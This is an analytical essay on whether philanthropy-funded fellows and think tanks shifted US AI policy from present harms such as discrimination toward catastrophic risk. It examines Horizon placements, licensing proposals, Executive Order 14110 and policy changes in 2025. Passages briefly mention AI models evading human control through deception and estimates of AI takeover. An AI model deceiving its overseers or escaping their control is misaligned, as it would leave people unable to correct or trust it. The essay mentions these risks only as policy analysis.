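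News events can also raise the congressional concern about catastrophe that critics attribute to staff. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic had jolted some lawmakers while Congress was still away from Washington. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were already working on an AI safety bill, which Gold's sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Attributing a jump in this concern to a fellow, in 2023 or in 2026, requires first checking what was in the news that week.

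## Evidence from reporting on who was placed where

Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, remains the fullest public account of where the funded staff worked. Its reporters drew on documents, interviews and the Horizon Institute's website, and found Horizon fellows working for senators who led on AI. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, were the lieutenants on AI legislation to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Each of the three had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had just proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments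 of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

Horizon listed its fellows online, so their placements are not in doubt. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where they came from, and he called for full disclosure. His complaint applies more to the funding than to the fellows' identities. Open Philanthropy had published the names, backgrounds and host offices of its first class of fellows in 2022. But someone who met a "Horizon fellow" in a Senate office a year later would have had to trace the salary through a little-known nonprofit to learn that Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy had funded it.

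The fellowship was cheap by Washington standards. Open Philanthropy put $2,869,940 into the 2022 class of 15, or about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to some host organizations and the cost of running the program. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying that year, according to Lazzaro, or about 24 times as much. But fellows have a kind of access that lobbyists don't, because they are already in the office when staff discuss a bill and don't have to ask for a meeting.

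Open Philanthropy gave far more to think tanks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021, Politico reported. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Both institutions said that funders do not control their research, and CSET's spokesperson added that some of its researchers emphasize AI's current harms. CSET's two grants total more than 30 times the cost of the first fellowship class, so the think tanks are probably the best place to start looking for the funder's influence in Washington.

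### What the fellows worked on

Ten of the 15 people in the first class went to think tanks, three to the executive branch and two to Congress. Five of the 15 specialized in biosecurity. In its first year, the program had three people working on AI inside the federal government: one with Heinrich, one with a Senate Commerce subcommittee and one at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. A second class had started work by the time Politico published its investigation.

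Politico asked the congressional offices what their fellows did. The table combines their answers with Open Philanthropy's description of Heinrich's 2022 fellow.

| Office | Part in AI policy in 2023 | What the fellow did, as far as anyone has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich | One of Schumer's three leads on AI | Technology, energy and the Senate AI Caucus; a fellow attended a closed Senate forum on AI |
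| Rounds | One of Schumer's three leads on AI | Attended the same forum; the office did not reply |
| Young | One of Schumer's three leads on AI | Mainly biotechnology, with "limited involvement" in AI policy |
| Blumenthal | Co-author of the licensing framework | The office would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing |
| House Science Committee | Helps develop AI rules | The committee's AI priorities, under its policy staff |
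| Senate Commerce Committee | Helps develop AI rules | Largely the CHIPS and Science Act; the committee later hired the fellow |

Young's office and the Commerce Committee don't fit the charge well. Young sat on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, and the fellow mostly supported that work. The CHIPS and Science Act is a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories and authorizes research, some of it on AI. Neither job required persuading a senator that AI might end humanity. Engineered pandemics are also on Open Philanthropy's list of catastrophes, so a biosecurity fellow may still have advanced the funder's cause. But the charge concerns what happened to AI policy, and a commission on biotechnology doesn't obviously take time away from facial recognition or hiring software.

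Some fellows worked on present harms. One member of the first class, who had studied algorithmic fairness, joined a project on equity in government technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows' subjects included auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and Russian biotechnology research. A fellow at the Department of Health and Human Services had helped run the government's free Covid test and mask program. Zwetsloot was choosing examples for an interviewer, so they show the program's range but are weak evidence of what the typical fellow did.

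Heinrich's and Rounds's offices fit the charge better. Photographs from the Senate's AI Insight Forum of September 2023, a closed meeting of senators, technology executives and researchers, show Horizon fellows from both. But the offices also had other outside help on AI. That month, the law firm Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed six AI fellows in the Senate, including one with Heinrich and one with Rounds. Some had previously worked for Microsoft, Meta or Google.

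When two programs place fellows in the same office, it is hard to credit or blame either one for the office's work. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has published a biography of a former AI fellow for Rounds who supported the office on AI, technology and security, without naming the program that paid for the post. An outsider who noticed a change in one of Rounds's bills could not tell from a job title which program's fellow had worked on it, if either had.

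The offices insisted that their own people were in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the fellow always worked under senior aides and that the senator decided policy. Almost any Senate office would say this about any junior employee, so it is weak evidence. A supervised fellow can also have a good deal of influence, particularly when the supervisor knows less about the subject. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* listed drafting legislation and educating members among the expected duties of the congressional posts. Those duties are ordinary for a congressional fellow, and they are also the ones that worried Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight.

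### The licensing proposal

The best-documented case of advocacy involves a think-tank researcher, and no fellow has been shown to have taken part. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND who had worked in the Biden White House, was circulating a detailed plan for Congress to require licenses for work on advanced AI. On April 19 he emailed it to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar, and wrote that he had already shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". He told them it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it, and his name, off the public internet.

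RAND confirmed the email's contents to Politico and said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was not final. That is hard to reconcile with his sending it to dozens of congressional staff. But the figure of 40 comes from Alstott, and RAND confirmed only that he wrote it. Nobody has identified the recipients or reported that any of them was a Horizon fellow.

Open Philanthropy made its $5.5 million grant to RAND in the same month, and RAND's spokesperson said that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. A grant made that April is unlikely to have produced a detailed plan that had reached 40 people by April 19, although the two organizations had presumably been talking for some time. It seems more likely that the funder backed people who already held these views. Funding researchers who already hold a view is ordinary philanthropy rather than corruption, but it puts more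 advocates for one position in front of Congress, just as buying their opinions would.

Others in the same network also openly supported licensing. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security whose work Open Philanthropy had funded in 2020, advocated it too.

Raji feared that licensing would entrench the leading companies, and Open Philanthropy's Levine replied that it would spare start-ups. Each was right about a different kind of start-up, because licensing with a high threshold leaves most small companies alone but burdens those that hope to catch up with OpenAI. Suppose that a license costs $5 million a year in audits, security and lawyers. A company that never builds a frontier model pays nothing. A company spending $1 billion on a frontier model pays an extra 0.5 percent, while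 a challenger trying to build one for $50 million pays an extra 10 percent.

Alstott's stated aim supports Raji on this point. He wanted licensing to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems, which means limiting who has them. Someone who thinks such a system could help a terrorist build a biological weapon will want few companies to own one, and will accept a more concentrated industry as a result. Raji sees that concentration as a harm in itself, so they would still disagree even if they agreed on the facts about compliance costs.

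The companies did not agree on licensing either. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners". Critics suspected a commercial motive because Moskovitz had put money into both companies. Clark's public opposition is some evidence against the idea that the network promoted licensing to protect those companies' market position.

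### How the program chose its fellows

Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows hold varied views on them. Politico's reporters contrasted this with a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". In the same document, Open Philanthropy promised to value ideological diversity and said that candidates need not share any particular worldview. Horizon's later page about the fellowship contained no similar passage about the funder's interests.

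Stronger evidence appeared on an effective altruism web forum, in Open Philanthropy's first call for applicants, from 2021. Besides the right seniority, Open Philanthropy said it would largely look for, first, "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", then a fit for policy work and some relevant expertise. It said the program aimed to enlarge the community of people working where US policy meets its own longtermist work.

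In Open Philanthropy's question-and-answer session on the forum that August, the team running the Technology Policy Fellowship compared it with TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science's fellowship, and said it expected fellows to have much the same experience. But in choosing participants, the team was "particularly excited" about people who shared the funder's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies. The application prompts it posted also required a statement on how applicants' interests and plans aligned with the funder's goals.

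The first class was therefore selected in a way that favored the funder's priorities. This does not make Zwetsloot's statement false, since he was describing Horizon in late 2023, by which time it ran the program as a separate organization, and a person can care about the long-term effects of AI without expecting it to kill everyone. Levine told Politico that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement", because Zwetsloot's team did that work as consultants. That may well be accurate too, but a funder has little need to screen applicants itself when its contractors are already looking for people who share its priorities.

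The fellows' published backgrounds are more mixed than the criteria would suggest, although Raji described the network as ideologically homogeneous. Three members of the first class had worked at institutes known for research on existential or extreme long-term risks, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Three others had worked on AI ethics, fairness or bias, and one of those had organized for Data for Black Lives, which is firmly on the ethics critics' side. The three from the existential-risk institutes all went to think tanks, and none of the five fellows in government listed such an institute in their biographies. Short official biographies can easily leave out a person's convictions, so they are weak evidence of what the five believed, though better evidence than the funder's name alone.

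The program's own account of matching in 2022 supports Zwetsloot's statement that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices. Finalists had to find a host themselves or leave the program, and all 15 in the first class found one. Staff helped them draw up a shortlist, introduced them to hiring managers and coached them for interviews. Each placement therefore required the agreement of both the office and the fellow.

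Venkatasubramanian accused Open Philanthropy of "planting various people in various places". Applicants and offices chose each other, which makes a plot to capture Schumer's lieutenants less plausible. Mutual choice could still produce similar placements, because people who care about AI policy will apply to the offices that write it. The evidence on matching fits better with a funder that trained and paid a group of like-minded applicants, then left the matching to them and the offices.

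### Paul Christiano and the AI Safety Institute

In March 2024, the news site VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, were in revolt over the expected hiring of Paul Christiano at its new AI Safety Institute. Christiano had helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback. A week later, *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, an opinion piece in the Daily Beast, repeated the story. It described a "mutiny" and said that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had fast-tracked someone who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at about 50 percent.

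On April 16, 2024, the Commerce Department announced that Christiano would be the institute's head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models. The claims that staff revolted and that Raimondo had hurried the hiring through rest on VentureBeat's unnamed sources. Staff may well have objected, since scientists at a standards agency would probably have had views on such a choice, but the public evidence does not show how many did or whether anyone resigned.

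The coin flip distorts what Christiano had said. On a podcast in 2023 he put the chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level at around 50 percent. In a post that April he gave separate estimates of a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in those ten years at 46 percent, which includes outcomes that people survive. These are still alarming estimates for a government official to hold, and an ethics critic would find them as speculative as the 50 percent figure.

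The government chose and employed Christiano, so unlike the fellows he was not a placement in the sense of the dispute, although Open Philanthropy had earlier funded the research nonprofit he founded. He also had more authority than a fellow, since he designed the government's tests. But the administration had decided to test frontier models before it hired him to do so. His appointment shows that officials regarded a leading member of the safety side as the right expert for the task, but it cannot show that he gave them the idea. The same announcement named Mark Latonero, known for work on technology and human rights, as head of international engagement, so the institute's leadership did not come from only one camp.

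### Horizon after 2023

Horizon kept growing after the bad press. It had placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and early 2026, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. That July, it reported more than 100 fellows and alumni in a call for applicants, published as Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Over 90 percent of alumni had gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government, including at the State Department and the Pentagon, so any influence they have will outlast the one-year fellowship.

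The program's 2027 class also has a new senior level for people with around 12 or more years of experience, who can expect to lead projects and advise senior decision-makers for at least $190,000 a year. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) describes a separate fellowship that puts experienced staff into executive branch offices for a year to work on subjects such as AI security and cybersecurity. Those subjects are close to the safety side's concerns, but also to what the Trump administration wants from AI experts, so demand from the offices could explain the emphasis just as well as the funders' preferences could.

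Horizon's donors have become harder to trace. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show about $30.1 million in grants to it from 2022 through 2024. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another $100,000 came from Open Philanthropy's political arm, which brings the couple's identifiable share to about 40 percent. Nearly 59 percent came through organizations that manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend gifts without being named in the filings. The filings therefore don't show how much of that money, if any, was also Moskovitz's. When Politico asked in 2023 what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer.

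Grantable reports that Horizon had $20 million in assets by the end of 2024, after spending $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. That reserve gives it some protection against any single donor. Zwetsloot had also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. This policy rules out an explicit trade of money for policy outcomes, but it doesn't address donors who simply expect that more people with a certain background will, on average, produce policies they like.

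Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and no longer runs the fellowship. Criticism that uses the old name can seem to be about a defunct organization, but the same philanthropy continues under the new name.

Horizon's main defense, that Congress lacks people who understand AI, has held up well. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, reported that as late as October 2026 no member of the House appeared to employ a staffer who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. Moran said that in other offices the person who handles AI also handles several other subjects. That shortage also strengthens the critics' worry, because an office that knows less about AI depends more on the one person who understands it.

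### Criticism from the political right

Conservatives quickly took up the story for their own reasons. The Daily Caller News Foundation summarized Politico's findings as a "left-wing" philanthropy shaping AI policy. The label fits the placements poorly. By late 2025 Horizon had put fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, according to the Washington Examiner, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows.

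The Examiner was mainly concerned with export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support because they fear what China would do with powerful AI. Horizon's profiles say that one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee did work "supporting export controls" and that another, at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, studied whether such controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. A third fellow worked for Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, when his office and Elizabeth Warren's wrote letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the best chips.

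Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. Horizon said that only the host organization directs a fellow's work. A person close to the institute said that fellows disagreed about export controls and that some had published essays against apocalyptic views of AI. It is reasonable to suspect that the fellow influenced the bill, but many senators who want to be tough on China have reached the same position without a Horizon fellow, and Banks may have reached it on his own.

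None of these complaints were made on behalf of people whom AI systems had wronged. The Examiner's article supports the ethics critics' claims about the presence and access of catastrophic-risk staff, but the policy concern it raises is about restrictions on chip sales, which have little to do with bias or surveillance. The gap between such attacks and the ethics critics' concerns widened in September 2026, when the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and a senior official there called the movement's ideology dangerous. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes these attacks as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation, which ethics critics want. A senator whom the Pentagon persuaded to distrust Horizon fellows would not become more interested in a law against discriminatory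 hiring software as a result.

### From access to influence

Blumenthal's licensing plan is the strongest candidate for an actual effect on policy. Funded researchers wanted licensing, Alstott had sent a proposal around Congress in April 2023, and Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow when he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published their framework that September. But in May, Altman had publicly asked for licensing in testimony to the subcommittee Blumenthal chaired. Governments also license drugs, airlines and nuclear plants, so a senator could have thought of the idea independently. Without drafts or testimony from Blumenthal's office, outsiders can't tell which of these influences shaped the plan, which Congress never enacted.

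There is somewhat better evidence that a witness can affect how a senator feels about a risk. Alstott testified on existential risk and biosecurity before a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee in September 2023. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said afterward that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". By his account, he was already frightened. Alstott also spoke as an invited witness at a public hearing, which is a normal way for an expert to influence Congress and does not depend on anyone paying for staff.

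Matheny himself made the strongest claim of influence. According to the Washington Examiner, he said at an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a major executive action expected the following week. He was in a position to know, but he also had reason to impress his staff. Even if he was right, "informed" could mean that RAND contributed anything from a footnote to a section of the text.

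Reporters can find out who worked where, and a leaked email can reveal what someone wanted, but the critics' charge also needs evidence of displacement. That is much harder to find, because displacement consists largely of things an office did not do, such as hearings a committee never scheduled. Neither Politico nor the Examiner identifies an office that dropped work on present harms after a fellow arrived, or a fellow who cut protections against discrimination from a bill.

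## Evidence from United States policy texts and agencies

The main federal statement on AI before ChatGPT, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, dealt almost entirely with present harms. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published it in October 2022. Its five principles were that people should have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, control over their data, notice when an automated system affects them, and a human to turn to when the system goes wrong. Its examples came from areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care, and it had no separate section on frontier models.

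The Blueprint was also nonbinding and not government policy, according to a notice at the front. It came with no money or staff. Critics can fairly use it to show what the White House emphasized about eight weeks before ChatGPT, but it is an awkward baseline because some later texts devoted a smaller share of their space to present harms while addressing them with more legal force.

### Executive Order 14110

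Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 addressed both agendas. Its text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), lists eight principles. Four cover workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The others cover safety and security, innovation, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. The opening section lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security, but not human extinction.

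The safety side's ideas are clearest in the order's definitions. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such a risk: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The third example, loss of control, has no counterpart in the Blueprint.

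Biden attached a reporting duty to that definition, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies did not need the government's permission. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden issued it. Outside estimates put no model released by then clearly above 10^26, although the duty also covered training that a company was only planning.

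On present harms, Biden mostly told departments to write guidance and reports. The Labor Department was to advise federal contractors on discrimination by hiring software, and the housing department was to address tenant screening. The health department had to plan for automated systems in public benefits, and the Justice Department had to report on AI in criminal justice.

This difference in legal force is the critics' best evidence from the order. The order's main new requirement for AI developers concerned catastrophic risk, while it promised only guidance for job applicants wrongly rejected by software. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in Georgetown University's AGORA policy archive, accordingly classifies the order as applying mainly to the government.

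The safety side can reply that the imbalance reflected the limits of the president's powers. Employers and landlords were already subject to civil rights law, and Biden could not create new duties for them without Congress. The order's definition of "agency" also excluded independent regulators, so he could only encourage those such as the Federal Trade Commission to act. This reply seems largely right, though officials still chose which problem to address through an unusual use of a defense law.

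Some evidence suggests that funded experts shaped the frontier provisions. Politico reported in December 2023 that the think tank RAND had helped with the drafting, and the reporting rule resembled policies that people in Open Philanthropy's network favored. If so, RAND helped add a rule on frontier models, but nobody has produced an earlier draft with stronger civil rights provisions that this work displaced. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that talk of existential harm diverts legislative attention, called the finished order "quite comprehensive".

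An executive order cannot appropriate money, so funding depended on Congress. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to do much of the testing work, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024. The government created no new institute for present harms, which fell to older agencies. These included the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law and had a budget of about $455 million that year. Neither figure is a good measure of priorities, because the EEOC spent little of its budget on discrimination involving software, and the institute's research agreement with outside partners also covered discriminatory behavior by models.

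### The 2024 memorandum on agencies' own AI

The same order led to the strongest federal rule of the period on present harms. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued a memorandum on how those agencies could use AI. It created two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. Rights-impacting AI included systems that influence decisions about benefits, policing, housing or federal employment.

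By December 1, 2024, agencies had to test such systems under realistic conditions, assess their effects and monitor them, or stop using them. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, consult affected groups, tell people about adverse decisions and give them a way to appeal to a human. People could opt out where practicable. These requirements are close to the Blueprint's principles, but they were binding on agencies.

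The memorandum required each agency to name a chief AI officer, which made someone responsible for the rules, but it provided no new funding. These officers could grant waivers, and agencies could ask for extra time. The memorandum did not cover national security systems.

The memorandum counts against a simple version of the displacement argument, because federal protection against discriminatory software grew while funded fellows were working in Washington. It doesn't refute the argument, since the White House might have issued the same rules sooner or extended them further without the alarm about catastrophe. The rules also covered only federal agencies, so they would not have helped Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false facial recognition match, or a job applicant whom a private employer's software had rejected.

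### The Senate roadmap and the reply to it

In May 2024 Chuck Schumer and the three senators who worked with him on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, published a roadmap for AI legislation. Heinrich, Rounds and Young had each hosted a Horizon fellow, so the roadmap is one of the first places to look for evidence that fellows shifted the Senate's attention toward extinction risk.

The senators' largest request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defense. On present harms, they asked committees to make sure existing law covered AI, consider gaps in it, involve workers and support a federal privacy law. On catastrophic risk, they asked committees to work out when the government should require testing before a model's release. They also wanted a better definition of artificial general intelligence and an estimate of how likely and dangerous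 it was.

That last request plausibly reflects the safety side's influence, although company executives had raised the same subject in the closed forums that preceded the roadmap. The request was also modest, and the roadmap neither set a compute threshold nor adopted the licensing plan that Jeff Alstott had circulated a year earlier. The document was advice to committees, and Congress never appropriated the $32 billion.

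The AI Now Institute, Accountable Tech and other civil-society groups replied that month with a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They objected that after months of forums the senators had offered the industry public money but given the public no enforceable protections. They mainly blamed the power of large technology companies over the process. The roadmap's contents support this charge better than the one against placed staff, because advocates of binding limits on frontier models had almost as much reason to be disappointed as advocates of a ban on discriminatory software.

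| Text | On present harms | On frontier models | Whom it bound | Money or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, October 2022 | Five principles | No specific rules | Nobody | None |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Guidance on hiring, housing, benefits and policing | Reports above 10^26 operations | Agencies, and developers for reports | Congress later gave the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million |
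| OMB memorandum, March 2024 | Testing, notice and appeal for AI that affects rights | No specific rules | Federal agencies | Chief AI officers, no new money |
| Senate roadmap, May 2024 | Requests to committees | Requests to committees | Nobody | $32 billion a year, proposed only |

Between 2022 and 2024, the share of federal AI policy devoted to present harms fell, but the number of enforceable duties concerning them rose from near zero. Critics can therefore cite the falling share as support for their view, while defenders can cite the growing number of duties.

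### Counts of documents and hearings

A more systematic study, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 20, 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on 24 kinds of risk, based on whether the document left the risk out, mentioned it briefly, or described specific measures against it, typically in at least a paragraph.

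| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |

The figure in the weapons row is uncertain because an appendix to the paper swaps the definitions of the weapons and fraud categories. The true figure for weapons may be the 160 mentions listed for fraud. One document can also mention several risks, so adding up the rows to get a total for each camp would count some documents more than once.

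AI pursuing its own goals appears in under 6 percent of the documents, less than half as many as mention discrimination. It should rank high if federal officials saw AI mainly as a threat to human survival. Officials gave more attention to weapons and dangerous capabilities, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have their own interest in those subjects. Hung and colleagues found that 415 documents, about 61 percent, mentioned the national security sector, compared with 170 for health care and social assistance and 93 for finance and insurance. Critics who think another concern crowded out patients and bank customers have better evidence for blaming national security than for blaming extinction risk.

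Harms to workers got the least attention of the present harms in the table. Only seven documents in six years contained specific measures on inequality and job quality. This is consistent with catastrophic risks displacing present harms on the agenda, but unions had trouble getting federal protections long before anyone funded AI fellows.

The study has large limits for this purpose. It gives no trend over time, so it cannot show whether attention to discrimination declined after 2023. It counts bills that died in committee as much as laws in force, and Biden's order as much as a section of a flood-monitoring law that mentions machine learning. The researchers chose Claude for the scoring after comparing several models with human experts on just six documents. The study's independence is also open to question, because the Cambridge AI Safety Hub coordinated the project and the documents came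 from AGORA, an archive run by CSET, a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy. That is a reason for someone outside the network to repeat the count, although a result biased toward the safety side's preferences would probably not have put rogue AI near the bottom.

In a second study using the same archive, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), Carvão, Adler and colleagues measured how closely the wording of 91 selected policies, and then of 883 American documents, matched descriptions of five goals. They found that texts nominally about safety also had substantial scores for civil rights and national security. On a scale of 0 to 100, the 20 policies they had chosen as examples of safety averaged 53.3 for safety and 54.7 for national security.

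The method can't establish that the two agendas reinforce each other, even though this result appears to support that view. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that the method measures whether a subject is present, not whether a provision promotes or restricts it, so an order telling agencies to stop working on algorithmic discrimination could score high on civil rights. The technique also tends to push scores toward the middle of the scale, which makes documents look more alike than they are.

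The paper describes two other projects. One analyzed short summaries of 204 AI bills introduced in Congress from 2021 to 2024. The other, by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, traced how language spread among 1,804 state and federal bills. As the paper describes them, neither project examined which offices had staff placed in them.

The best study of hearings is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyzes the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Richard Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The subcommittee is central to the dispute. Blumenthal proposed licensing for advanced AI and had a Horizon fellow in 2023. Leach grouped about 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three that technology companies promoted and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable,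 and American companies are defending American values.

Extinction is not one of the three, even though Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists on the safety side, testified. Both had signed the letter asking for a pause. Blumenthal told one hearing that he didn't think a pause would happen and compared AI to a gold rush. At least on that point, he heard the safety side's case but agreed with the companies that development would continue.

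Leach exaggerates in describing the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach's text counts ten of 16 participants as industry, but the paper's own list has 21 people, eight of them classed purely as current industry. Several others have mixed labels, including Bengio, a university scientist. The list does support the narrower complaint that no witness came from a labor union or a major civil rights organization, while four came from the media, three of them executives or trade association heads. Two hearings dealt with present harms, to journalism and to elections, but harms to workers or people denied benefits were mostly not on the agenda.

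Leach was looking for industry influence and did not count how often each theme came up. The same transcripts also contain plenty of discussion of existential risk. The study is therefore better evidence that companies shaped the discussion than that funded advocates did not shape it.

All of these studies also miss much of what agencies do. In August 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit over software that had automatically rejected older applicants. The commission sued under a 1967 age discrimination law that does not mention AI, so a search for AI policies would not find it. The 10^26 threshold, by contrast, appears in many documents but applied to few companies. Policy texts also cannot show how many investigators an agency assigns to a problem, which complaints it drops, or how senior officials spend their time.

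### What happened in 2025

Trump's return to office was close to a test of these explanations. If safety staff had been the main obstacle to work on present harms, that work should have recovered as their influence fell, but if politics was the main cause, both safety staff and the people working on present harms should have lost influence.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day. Three days later he signed a replacement (Federal Register, 2025) directing officials to immediately review every policy, rule and other action taken under Biden's order. The revocation removed the reporting threshold and the basis for much of the guidance on hiring, housing and benefits.

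OMB replaced its memorandum in April 2025. The new version merged the two old categories into one, "high-impact AI", which still includes systems that affect civil rights, benefits and access to housing or credit. Agencies must still test and monitor these systems, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. But OMB dropped the right to opt out and the specific duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

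At NIST, fairness work lost more than safety work did. Wired reported in March 2025 that the agency had sent the AI Safety Institute's research partners a new agreement without the previous references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". NIST also stopped encouraging partners to find and fix models' discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth, and instead asked for work to reduce "ideological bias". Until the new administration removed it, fairness had been part of the research agenda at an institute whose head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, one of the best-known AI safety researchers.

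In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a break with censorship and regulation, but CAISI kept much of the institute's work. It is the companies' main contact for voluntary testing, and its priorities include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and risks from foreign models.

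Critics can find support in that outcome. The government had rejected the word "safety" but kept the tests for weapons risks and discarded the work on fairness. The safety side had defined AI risk as a set of dangerous capabilities that specialists could measure, a definition that even a president opposed to civil rights regulation could use. The events of 2025 fit this redefinition version of the charge better than the competition version.

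The safety side replies that the administration was attacking civil rights enforcement everywhere. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to reduce enforcement of disparate-impact liability, the legal rule that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects even if nobody intended it. That rule matters a great deal for software, where there is usually no intent to prove, but the order covered employment, lending and housing in general, so it would be hard to blame on an AI fellowship. Effective altruism also isn't needed to explain the administration's interest in weapons and Chinese models.

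Civil rights organizations tend to blame President Trump. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) analyzes a Trump order that treats AI as a matter of national security, cybersecurity and innovation and does not mention civil rights or algorithmic discrimination. The foundation calls it the latest step in "a deliberate rollback" that began with the revocation of Biden's order. It describes Biden's order, which included a compute threshold, as a framework that advanced equity. In *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, the former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows writes that discussion of AI is almost exclusively about profits and the race for global dominance, and she does not name extinction as a distraction.

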